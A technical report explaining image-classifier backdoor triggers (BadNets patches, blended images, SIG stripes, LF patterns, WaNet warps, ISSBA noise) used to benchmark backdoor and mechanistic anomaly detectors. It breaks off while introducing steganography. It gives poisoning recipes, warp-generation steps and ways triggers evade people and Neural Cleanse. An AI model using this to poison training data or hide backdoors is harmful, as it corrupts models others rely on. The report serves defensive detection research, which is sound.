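# Blended, warping and sample-specific triggers in image backdoor benchmarks

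## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what is a detector asked to do?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as digits, traffic signs or animals. A backdoored classifier does this normally on ordinary pictures, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when a picture contains a particular alteration, called the trigger. The simplest trigger is a patch, a small mark in one region of the image. Spread triggers instead alter most or all of the image. Tests of defences often use three of them: a second picture blended in at low opacity, the slight geometric warp of the WaNet attack, and the faint noise of the ISSBA attack, which differs from image to image. Attackers implant these triggers in a network in much the same way as a patch, which is the easiest case to follow.

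### Planting a backdoor with data

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave one of the first demonstrations of a backdoored image classifier in *BadNets* (2017). They started with an ordinary network that read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every unaltered image. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave each copy a false label, and put the copies in the training set. Then they trained the same network again.

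Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all the labelled examples, without identifying the trigger to the network. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write that total as two sums, one over clean images with their true labels and one over poisoned images with the attacker's labels. The training data therefore includes stamped 7s labelled "1" and thousands of unstamped 7s labelled "7". Only the stamp reliably distinguishes the two groups, so weights that fit both have to respond to it.

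Gu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the false labels. In 90 separate runs, one for each ordered pair of digits, they relabelled stamped copies of one digit as the other. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of stamped images failed to get the attacker's label. They also ran an all-to-all attack, in which each stamped digit takes the label of the next digit up. That worked on more than 99% of stamped images, and average error on clean images was slightly lower than in a network trained without the backdoor. Many later experiments use a third scheme, all-to-one, in which stamped images of every class get the same target label. An all-to-one network can assign that label from the trigger alone, whereas an all-to-all network still has to recognise a stamped 7 to label it 8.

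The second BadNets experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With the yellow square, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The team then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

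Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a single-pixel patch is often enough for a success rate above 95%. Their paper, *TrojanZoo*, presents an early software platform for comparing attacks and defences.

### What researchers measure

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and a changed label. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned ones. In an all-to-one attack, they are all labelled as one target class. If the attacker takes them from the other nine classes, the target class grows from 5,000 images to 7,500, and a third of it is poisoned. Methods that inspect a training set class by class therefore work with a much higher share of poisoned images in the target class than the overall rate of 5%.

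The resulting model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's label. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the ASR, since a picture of a 1 classified as "1" doesn't show that the trigger had any effect. An attacker wants a high ASR, but also wants clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, because clean accuracy is usually all that the victim can check.

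Detectors often work with a third quantity, the latent representation, which is the vector of activations that an image produces in a chosen layer, usually the last hidden one. In the MNIST network, that layer turns an image of 784 pixels into 512 numbers, and the final layer computes the ten class scores from only those 512 numbers. So if the network classifies a stamped 7 as a 1, the 7's latent representation must be on the class 1 side of the final layer's decision boundary. But it may still lie in a separate region from the representations of genuine 1s, and much detection research relies on this separation.

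BadNets gave some early support to the idea that a backdoor leaves detectable traces inside a network. In a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. The trigger didn't affect the other neurons in that layer. A backdoor with such distinct activations should be easy to find if a detector examines the right neurons.

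### Data suppliers and trainers

*BadNets* describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a large network. The user sends a contractor the network's design, gets back the trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. The private images contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes. The contractor can produce the weights in any way, including adding training images, changing the training algorithm's settings, or writing the weights by hand.

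Guo and colleagues call this full control. Under partial control, the attacker influences only part of the process, typically by slipping images into a data set that somebody else will train on. The stamping recipe needs only partial control, although Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings in some runs to make the error converge.

An attacker who controls training can add a term to the training objective that rewards the backdoor directly, or can optimise the trigger and the weights together. An attacker who only supplies data depends on someone else's ordinary training run to learn the pattern. A defender who trains on poisoned data still has the data and can search it, but a customer of a malicious trainer has only the finished model and whatever inputs arrive later.

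### Three jobs for a detector

"Backdoor detection" can mean any of three tasks. The first is to remove poisoned images from a training set while discarding as few clean ones as possible. The second is to decide whether a model has a backdoor, given its weights but no example of the trigger. The third is to pass or flag each new input at run time, when the model in use may have a backdoor. STRIP, an older method for the third task, mixes the incoming image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are on the mixtures.

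The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) predicts that detecting an attack at run time will be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", because a run-time detector can examine the triggered input. The same essay introduced a more general form of the run-time task, called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

Its motivating example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and for some plan of action it predicts that the diamond will still be on screen. Normally that is because the diamond will still be in the vault, but it could also be because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The goal is to determine whether the model made its prediction for the usual reason, but the output doesn't help because the predicted picture is the same either way.

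*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the task operationally. The defender receives a trained model and knows nothing about its training data or procedure. The defender also has a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. For each untrusted input, the detector must decide whether the model's output comes from the mechanisms at work on the trusted set or from a mechanism absent there. The defender has no labelled examples of anomalies, which would make this an ordinary classification problem.

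A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, and ignore odd-looking inputs that the model processes as usual. This definition does not mention triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) gives this as the main difference from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that some rare pattern in the input causes the anomaly.

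Researchers test detectors on backdoors mostly because they can create them on demand. Keenan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably obtain models that develop deceptive reasoning on their own, while anyone can train a backdoored model. A backdoored classifier can reach the same answer in two clearly different ways. For example, it may label a picture "airplane" because of the wings or because of a checkerboard in the corner. Because the experimenter put the checkerboard there, the ground truth is known and scoring a detector is simple. The Alignment Research Center made backdoor attacks the first empirical problem on its list for much the same reason, adding that they work even in tiny models. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, also count existing backdoor attacks as ready-made benchmarks, though they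 worry that any benchmark with a known ground truth may not represent real cases well.

### BackdoorBench and its map of triggers

Many of those ready-made attacks come from BackdoorBench, a public collection of code, trained models and results. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, though these do not cover every possible combination. The main evaluation tests 12 attacks against 16 defences across four image data sets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

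The benchmark sums up each pairing in one number, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). DER is the fall in ASR minus the fall in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two, with any rise counted as a fall of zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts ASR from 100% to 5% but lowers clean accuracy by three points scores 0.96.

BackdoorBench also sorts attacks by the kind of trigger, and this report uses three of its distinctions. A local trigger changes a small part of the image, while a global one changes much of it. An additive trigger mixes a pattern into the existing pixels, while a non-additive one changes the image in some other way, such as by moving pixels. In Pang and colleagues' general formula for additive mixing, each new pixel inside a chosen region is (1 − a) times the old pixel plus a times the pattern, where a is the opacity, and pixels outside the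 region stay the same. A tiny region with full opacity gives the BadNets square. A sample-agnostic trigger is the same on every image, while a sample-specific one varies from image to image.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Coverage | Mixing | Across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data only | local | additive | sample-agnostic |
| Blended | data only | global | additive | sample-agnostic |
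| WaNet | data and training | global | non-additive | sample-specific |
| ISSBA ("SSBA" in the benchmark) | data only | global | non-additive | sample-specific |

Some of these entries are debatable. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (2021), which introduced ISSBA, describes its trigger as additive noise, and so does *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences. A neural network produces the altered image, which makes the process non-additive, but subtracting the original image always leaves a noise pattern that can be described as additive. WaNet is similarly hard to classify. Wu and colleagues mark its trigger as "static" in their classification but group it with the "dynamic" attacks in their analysis. The warping rule is fixed, but the pixel changes it produces depend on the image, so the label depends on which of the two is being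 classified.

The table also shows that most of these attacks differ in several ways at once, so comparing them isolates little. BadNets and WaNet differ in every column, so if a detector does worse on WaNet, the cause may be the warp, the attacker's control over training, or both. BadNets and Blended are easier to compare because they share a threat model, a way of mixing and a fixed pattern, and differ only in how much of the image the trigger covers and how visible it is. Even these differences seem to affect defences. Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored well against BadNets, but most got low ratings against Blended on all four data sets.

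## How does a trigger blended over the whole image work?

A blended trigger lies over the whole image like a watermark. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced it in the same year as BadNets. It follows the mixing formula of Pang and colleagues, with a region that takes in every pixel:

x' = (1 − a)x + aT

Here x is the original image, T is the trigger picture at the same size, and a is the opacity, a number from 0 to 1. The formula applies separately to every colour value of every pixel. Suppose a is 0.2, and a colour value is 0.8 in the image and 0.3 in the trigger picture. The new value is (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. An opacity of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and an opacity of 1 replaces it with the trigger picture.

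Subtracting the original image from the poisoned one gives the change, x' − x = a(T − x). This depends on x, so the same picture T changes each image slightly differently. A white area in T hardly alters a bright sky, but it lightens dark fur. The change has two parts. The −ax part slightly dims the original image, and the aT part adds a faint copy of T. This copy is identical in every poisoned image, so the model can learn to associate it with the attacker's label, just as it does with a patch.

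### The face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues assumed an insider who can add a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system, but knows neither the network nor the other training images. Their data set had about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos, showing 1,283 people. They tried two trigger pictures, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise. In each run they blended one of these into some faces, labelled them all as the same target person, and trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch. They then tested the network on other faces with the trigger blended in, sometimes at a different opacity, and counted a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

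| Trigger picture | Opacity in training | Poisoned images | ASR at test opacity 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not given |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | not given |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | not given |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | not given |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
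| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

The smallest attack used 115 poisoned images, or about one for every 5,000 clean ones. The largest used 1,154, and most of its success rates at a test opacity of 0.2 were above 95%. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 95.6% and 97.9%, compared with 97.8% for a network without a backdoor. Blending in a picture other than the trigger never produced the target label.

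In every row, the ASR rises with the opacity at test time. The network trained on 115 noise-blended faces at an opacity of 0.2 gave the target label to almost no new faces at a test opacity of 0.1, about half at 0.2, and nearly all at 0.5. With the cartoon, training at an opacity of only 0.02 gave an ASR of 83% at a test opacity of 0.2. When Chen and colleagues fed in the trigger picture alone, equivalent to an opacity of 1, they always got the target class.

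It is plausible that the network learns a rough measure of how much of T is present, plus a threshold, and that training at a fainter opacity sets a lower threshold. The results for 1,154 noise-blended faces fit this explanation. At a test opacity of 0.1, the network trained at 0.1 reached an ASR of 45%, while the one trained at 0.2 reached only 14%. At a test opacity of 0.2, they were nearly equal, at 96% and 93%.

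Wu and colleagues later varied the training and test opacities independently on CIFAR-10, from 0.01 to 0.4. They also found that stronger test triggers activate the backdoor more reliably once the opacity passes a threshold, which was about 0.05 at a poisoning rate of 5%. At higher poisoning rates, a backdoor trained at one opacity worked more readily at another. A filter on the training set and a detector at run time may therefore face quite different triggers from the same attack, because the attacker can hide a faint version in the training data and use a strong one later.

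The choice of picture also matters, but its effect differed between networks. DeepID learned the cartoon at a much lower opacity than the noise. Chen and colleagues then attacked VGG-Face, a larger network in which every layer but the last was already trained on clean faces and kept fixed. There the cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach an ASR of 92.7%, while the noise needed 11 to reach 99.9%. The comparison is uneven because they tested the noise at an opacity of 0.5 and the cartoon at 0.2. Still, the gap is so wide that the fixed layers probably responded distinctively to noise even before the attack.

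Chen and colleagues also blended pictures of glasses into the faces, at an opacity of 0.2 in training and 1 at test time. With 57 poisoned images, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they alter a larger area. The two pairs also differ in colour and shape, so this is only weak evidence that altering a larger area helps by itself.

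### Fainter at each pixel, no weaker overall

Most later tests use much smaller images. *BaDExpert* (2023) is typical. Its CIFAR-10 attacks include a 3 by 3 BadNets patch and a 32 by 32 Hello Kitty image blended in at 20% opacity, each with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images. *BAN* (2024) also uses 20% opacity but blends in Gaussian noise, so "Blend" does not always mean the same trigger.

A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which here run from 0 to 1. A 3 by 3 patch covers 27 of them. Suppose that it changes each one by about 0.5. The usual measure of total change is the L2 norm: square every change, add up the squares, and take the square root. For the patch this gives

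0.5 × √27 ≈ 2.6

Now blend in a picture at a = 0.2. If image and picture differ by about 0.35 at a typical value, each value changes by 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the total is

0.07 × √3,072 ≈ 3.9

The blend changes each value about one-seventh as much as the patch does, but it changes 114 times as many values, and its total is 50% larger. The two totals would be equal at a blend opacity of about 0.13.

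The L2 norm is a useful measure of a change to an image because it is the most that the change can move the output of a unit that computes a weighted sum of all the pixel values, if the weights have an L2 norm of 1. The output moves this far when the weights have the same pattern as the change. Thousands of tiny shifts can therefore add up to as large a signal as a few big ones. In a convolutional network, the early filters each cover only a small window, so the adding up has to happen over several layers.

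In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) model a trigger as a fixed shift added to each poisoned input. This is only approximately true of a blend, which also dims the image. They derive upper and lower bounds on the model's error. The poisoning rate, the distribution of clean data, and the trigger's L2 size and direction determine these bounds. With the other factors fixed, a larger shift makes the attack more successful. So does a shift in a direction in which clean data vary little, because few clean inputs can then be confused with triggered ones. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift along it is enough for the attack to succeed.

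This may help explain how a cartoon at 2% opacity could plant a backdoor, but not why DeepID learned the cartoon more easily than the noise. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, so clean images vary little in noise-like directions, and in this theory noise should be the better trigger for its size. Deep networks evidently learn some patterns more easily than others for reasons the bounds don't include.

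The worked totals are also only rough guides. A white patch on a black corner changes each value by 1 instead of 0.5, so its total is 5.2, more than the blend's. A large pixel change does not necessarily produce a large separation in latent representations, because a network can amplify some changes and suppress others.

Training curves suggest that the blend is a strong signal. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images separately. For Blended, the loss mostly fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and faster still at higher opacities and poisoning rates. For BadNets, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. They suggest that the BadNets patch is too small to survive the random alterations that training routinely makes to images.

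The usual blend is also not especially well hidden. Wu and colleagues class it as invisible, but Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.2, although the noise was still hard to notice. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which uses BackdoorBench's default opacity, also describes the change as visible, and calls the attack very challenging for all defences because of its high opacity. Invisibility to people is apparently not what makes the standard blend hard to defend against.

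### Stripes and smooth patterns

Two other triggers in BackdoorBench, SIG and LF, also add one fixed pattern to the whole image.

SIG adds a sine wave. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, define the value that it adds in row i and column j as

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is their height on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The row number doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the result is a set of vertical stripes. With their settings for traffic signs, Δ = 20 and f = 6, a 32-pixel image gets six faint stripes, which they describe as almost invisible. On the scale of the worked example the total change is about 3.1, between the patch and the blend.

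SIG also differs from Blended by leaving the labels unchanged. Barni and colleagues added the signal only to images that already belonged to the target class, so nobody inspecting the data would find a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can learn to classify these images from their ordinary features and ignore the stripes.

The attacker therefore has to poison much more of the class. In tests on handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a gradual ramp in brightness instead of stripes. Success dropped quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target class, and even at 20%, the ASR ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the digit. Strengthening the signal at test time also helped here. With 4 as the target and 30% of its images poisoned, raising the ramp's strength from 30 to 80 increased the ASR from 67% to 90%.

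*BaDExpert* uses a poisoning rate of 2% for SIG, against 0.3% for Blended, to get a considerable ASR. On CIFAR-10, 2% is 1,000 images, or a fifth of the target class. A rate of 10%, the highest in BackdoorBench, would poison every image in the class. Barni and colleagues warn that if too many of the target images carry the signal, the network may rely on it and fail to learn what the class really looks like. So a detector's results on SIG and on Blended differ for reasons besides the shape of the trigger.

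LF, short for low frequency, was a response to a weakness in earlier triggers, which left excess energy at high frequencies. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) broke images down into waves of different frequencies. Smooth shading shows up at low frequencies, and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels show up at high ones. Natural images are mostly smooth, so most of their energy is at low frequencies. A patch adds sharp edges, and a blend overlays two unrelated pictures whose light and dark areas don't line up. Both increase the differences between neighbouring pixels, which adds the excess high-frequency energy even when the blend is hard to see.

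Zeng and colleagues wanted a trigger without that excess. The simple method of blurring an existing pattern, which they tried with random patches and natural images, gave an average ASR of only about 76% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 85.5% to about 76%. Their better method starts with a blank trigger and a network already trained on clean data. For each image that the network does not yet assign to the target class, the algorithm calculates a small change that would push the image towards that class, smooths the change with a low-pass filter, and adds it to the trigger. It repeats this until the accumulated pattern causes enough errors across the data set, and then makes the most common wrong label the target.

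The finished pattern already misleads an ordinary network to some extent, so the network does not have to learn the backdoor from scratch. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 97.3% with clean accuracy of 84.5%. The ASR was about 95% within the first pass through the training data, when training accuracy was still below 30%. The smoothness limits the pattern's frequencies but not the size of the change. Wu and colleagues found that LF images can differ markedly from clean ones on one standard measure of image quality, which they attribute to the lack of a limit on size.

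## How does WaNet turn a slight warp into a trigger?

Patches, blends and stripes all add a pattern to an image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed a trigger that instead warps the image very slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet that someone had tugged in several places. They argue that people quickly spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which neural networks detect well.

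Nguyen and Tran chose an elastic warp, which moves distant parts of the image in different directions but neighbouring pixels almost together. Shifting, rotating or tilting the whole picture would have much the same effect as photographing the scene from another position, so a triggered image could be identical to an ordinary clean one.

### Building the warp

The attacker generates one warp and applies it to every image, in training and later in use. Generating it takes four steps:

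1. Lay an even grid of k by k control points over the image. Give each point two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for its horizontal displacement and one for its vertical displacement.
2. Divide all these numbers by their mean absolute value, so that their average size is exactly 1. Then multiply them by the strength, s.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the control points. Every pixel now has its own displacement.
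4. Clip the displacements so that none of them points outside the image. Otherwise a black or plain strip could appear at the border and give the trigger away.

In one line, with A for the random numbers, ↑ for the enlargement and φ for the clipping, the finished warping field is

M = φ(↑(s × A / mean|A|))

To warp an image x, the attacker computes each pixel of the new image x' from the old one:

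x'(i, j) = x((i, j) + M(i, j))

M gives the place in the original image where each new pixel gets its colour. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, which is called bilinear interpolation.

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 random numbers determine the whole trigger. A larger k adds more bends and makes them tighter, and a larger s makes them deeper. Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. On CIFAR-10, ASR was lower when either setting was too small. They argue that barely altered images with the attacker's label then act like a few labelling mistakes, which have little effect on training. As the settings increased, ASR rose gradually and levelled off near 100%.

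Others have used the warp with a much finer grid. *DIAGNOSIS* (2023) sets k to a tenth of the image height by default. It uses the warp to mark pictures so that their owner can detect unauthorised training of image generators.

### A quarter of a pixel

A strength of 0.5 sounds like an average shift of half a pixel, but in practice the shift is about half that. The unit is clearest in the training code. RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), a public repository for a backdoor detector, includes a copy of this code and links to the original release. The code divides the displacement by the image height, and measures it on a scale that runs from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. A row of 32 pixels has 31 steps from the first pixel to the last, so one pixel step is 2/31 of a unit. The average displacement at a control point is therefore

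(0.5 / 32) ÷ (2 / 31) ≈ 0.24 pixels

horizontally, and the same vertically. Dividing the random numbers by their mean absolute value stretches their range to roughly −2 to 2, so the largest shift in either direction is about 0.48 pixels. Taking both directions together, a control point moves about 0.37 pixels on average, and pixels between control points tend to move a little less. Because the code divides by the image height, these distances are nearly the same at any resolution, which makes the warp relatively weaker on a larger image.

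Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour has a value of 0.8. If the warp samples 0.24 pixels to the right, the new value is 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34. If both pixels have a value of 0.2, the new value is still 0.2. The change at each pixel is roughly the displacement multiplied by the local slope in brightness. The warp therefore leaves plain areas unchanged and alters edges and texture, so its pixel changes differ from image to image.

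The total change is also likely to be smaller than for the triggers in the earlier worked example. If neighbouring values differ by about 0.1, a shift of 0.24 pixels changes each value by 0.024. Over 3,072 values, the L2 norm is then

0.024 × √3,072 ≈ 1.3

The warp's total is half the patch's 2.6 and a third of the blend's 3.9. It would be lower for an image with a plain background and higher for a heavily textured one.

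A network given a warped image does not have the original, so it cannot measure the displacement directly. It can't rely on exact positions either, because after warping, the code randomly flips images, shifts many by up to five pixels and rotates many by up to ten degrees. The network has to find some local trace of the warp, such as slightly bent edges or the faint blur left by averaging. Several such traces could be enough to fit the training data, but some may not be ones the attacker wants the network to use.

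### Noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Clean accuracy and ASR were both high, but they concluded that the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. Their remedy was a third kind of training image, which they call noise mode. For each training image, the program now chooses at random between three treatments:

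| Probability | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | unchanged | true |
| 10% | warped by M | attacker's |
| 20% | warped by M plus random jitter | true |

The jitter is a random displacement added to the warp and drawn separately for every pixel. Nguyen and Tran call it Gaussian, but in both their formula and their code it is uniform between −1 and 1, in the units of M. Its average size is 0.5 in those units, or 0.24 pixels, equal to the average size of the warp at its control points. The jitter is less smooth than the warp because it moves each pixel independently, while the warp moves neighbouring pixels together.

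A noise-mode image contains the whole warp with added roughness, and keeps its true label. Any trace that both kinds of warped image share, such as blur from interpolation, is therefore not a reliable sign of the attacker's label. The network has to use something that appears in smooth warps but not in jagged ones.

The program also makes these choices again for each batch during training. In the *FeatureRE* copy, each batch of 128 images contains 12 triggered images, 24 noise-mode images and 92 unchanged ones. The same photograph can carry the trigger in one pass through the data and be clean in the next. The 10% poisoning rate therefore applies to each batch, and there is no fixed set of poisoned images for a defender to search. This suits an attacker with full control of training. BackdoorBench uses a similar procedure. Its documentation for *attack.Wanet* defines the poisoning rate as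 a rate within a batch and lists a separate setting for the share of noise-mode images.

Nguyen and Tran tested whether noise mode mattered by training networks with and without it and running Neural Cleanse on both. Neural Cleanse is a defence that tries to reconstruct a patch trigger from a trained network. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to that class, and it flags the network if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

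For the "airplane" class in a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's search produced a large pattern shaped somewhat like an airplane. For the backdoored network trained without noise mode, it produced a few scattered points, and Neural Cleanse flagged the network. For the one trained with noise mode, it produced a large pattern similar to the clean network's, and Neural Cleanse did not flag it.

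The scattered points are good evidence that the first network had learned something simpler than the intended warp, since changing a handful of pixels could activate its backdoor. Nguyen and Tran do not identify the artefacts further. Blur alone probably does not explain them, because the random rotations in training also blur many clean images by interpolating between pixels.

According to VinAI Research's *WaNet* code release, Neural Cleanse is unstable and its anomaly score can vary between runs. A single pass or failure would therefore be weak evidence, but Nguyen and Tran found the same contrast between sparse and full patterns on MNIST and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and with a second target class.

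Noise mode is also meant to tie the backdoor to one particular warp, but the evidence for this is weaker. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 93.55% of noise-mode test images correctly, which Nguyen and Tran describe as correct recognition under a random warp. But these images contain the attacker's own warp plus jitter, so a network that responded to any smooth warp of about the right strength could pass the same test.

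### Success rates

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, which they sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth. The noise column gives accuracy on noise-mode images.

| Data set | Label scheme | Clean accuracy | ASR | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | all-to-one | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
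| CIFAR-10 | all-to-one | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | all-to-one | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | all-to-one | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |
| MNIST | all-to-all | 99.44% | 95.90% | 94.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | all-to-all | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
| GTSRB | all-to-all | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |
| CelebA | all-to-all | 78.73% | 78.58% | 76.12% |

The backdoor lowers accuracy only slightly. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) report in *BppAttack* that a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor reached 94.88% accuracy, 0.7 points above the all-to-one WaNet network. The choice of random warp also has little effect on the ASR. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different warp, and the ASR averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21 points.

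The all-to-one ASR may be very slightly too high. The *FeatureRE* code counts test images that already belong to the target class, while Guo and colleagues exclude them. If the published CIFAR-10 figure includes these images, removing them would lower it by only about 0.05 points.

ASR is lower in the all-to-all attacks, especially on CelebA, where it falls from 99.33% to 78.58%. These attacks also depend on recognising the true class, so ordinary classification errors count as failures. Clean accuracy on CelebA is only 78.73%, almost the same as the ASR, so the lower ASR does not mean that the network often misses the warp. The two figures are about one point apart on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST the gap is 3.5 points, so the trigger itself probably fails more often there.

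Nguyen and Tran also tested whether the trigger still works after an image is photographed. They displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the attacker's label to 96% of the triggered ones. This is surprising because photographing a screen adds its own blur and distortion, and the warp moves pixels by only a fraction of a pixel. The sample is small, so 48 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The attacker also had to warp the images digitally before displaying them, which is less convenient than using a physical trigger such as a Post-it note on a stop sign.

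*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies the recipe, with the same 70%, 10% and 20% split, to a different kind of model, CLIP, which matches pictures with text descriptions. The attack works through prompt tuning, which adapts the model by training a small set of added inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ASR was 96.3% for classes used in the tuning and 90.0% for other classes. Results varied more across the nine data sets than Nguyen and Tran's did. The lowest ASR was 80.1% for classes used in the tuning and 44.4%, on satellite images, for other classes.

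### Can people see the warp?

For their human study, Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic-sign images and made a triggered copy of each, giving 50 images per attack. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and what to look for, then asked them to judge whether each image was genuine. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The ReFool attack disguises its trigger as a reflection in glass.

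| Trigger | Wrong on triggered images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet misled people far more often than the older triggers did, but Nguyen and Tran overstate this when they call its images undetectable by humans. Participants recognised 61% of the warped images and wrongly suspected only 17% of the clean ones, which is better than guessing, where 50% of answers would be wrong. Some of the warping was evidently visible. Nguyen and Tran mention a circular sign that was not entirely round and another sign with a slightly curved edge.

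Traffic signs are probably a hard case for the attacker because people know their edges should be straight or evenly round. A bent outline would be less noticeable on a frog. The participants also knew about the attack and what form it took, unlike someone casually looking through images.

Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the study with the same design and found similar results. Their participants were wrong on 30.9% of the WaNet set and on at most 9.8% of the set for any older trigger. Wang, Zhai and Ma's own trigger, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, fooled participants 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) also note that people can still spot warped images in some cases, because the pixel changes remain relatively large. Both teams were promoting rival attacks and had a reason to stress WaNet's flaws, but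 Nguyen and Tran's own figures support their criticism.

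## How does ISSBA give each image its own trigger?

In ISSBA, a neural network takes each image as input and computes faint noise to add to it. The method comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking things such as photographs. WaNet, by contrast, applies the same warp to every image, so the pixel changes differ only because the images differ.

### Hiding a message in a picture

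A simple form of digital steganography overwrites the last binary digit of each colour value. Suppose a value is 134, which a computer stores as 10000110. To hide a 1, the program changes the last digit to 1, making the value 135. To hide a 0, it leaves the value alone. No value moves by more than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too little for people to notice. The recipient reads the last digits to recover the message. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has room for 3,072 bits, one for each colour value.

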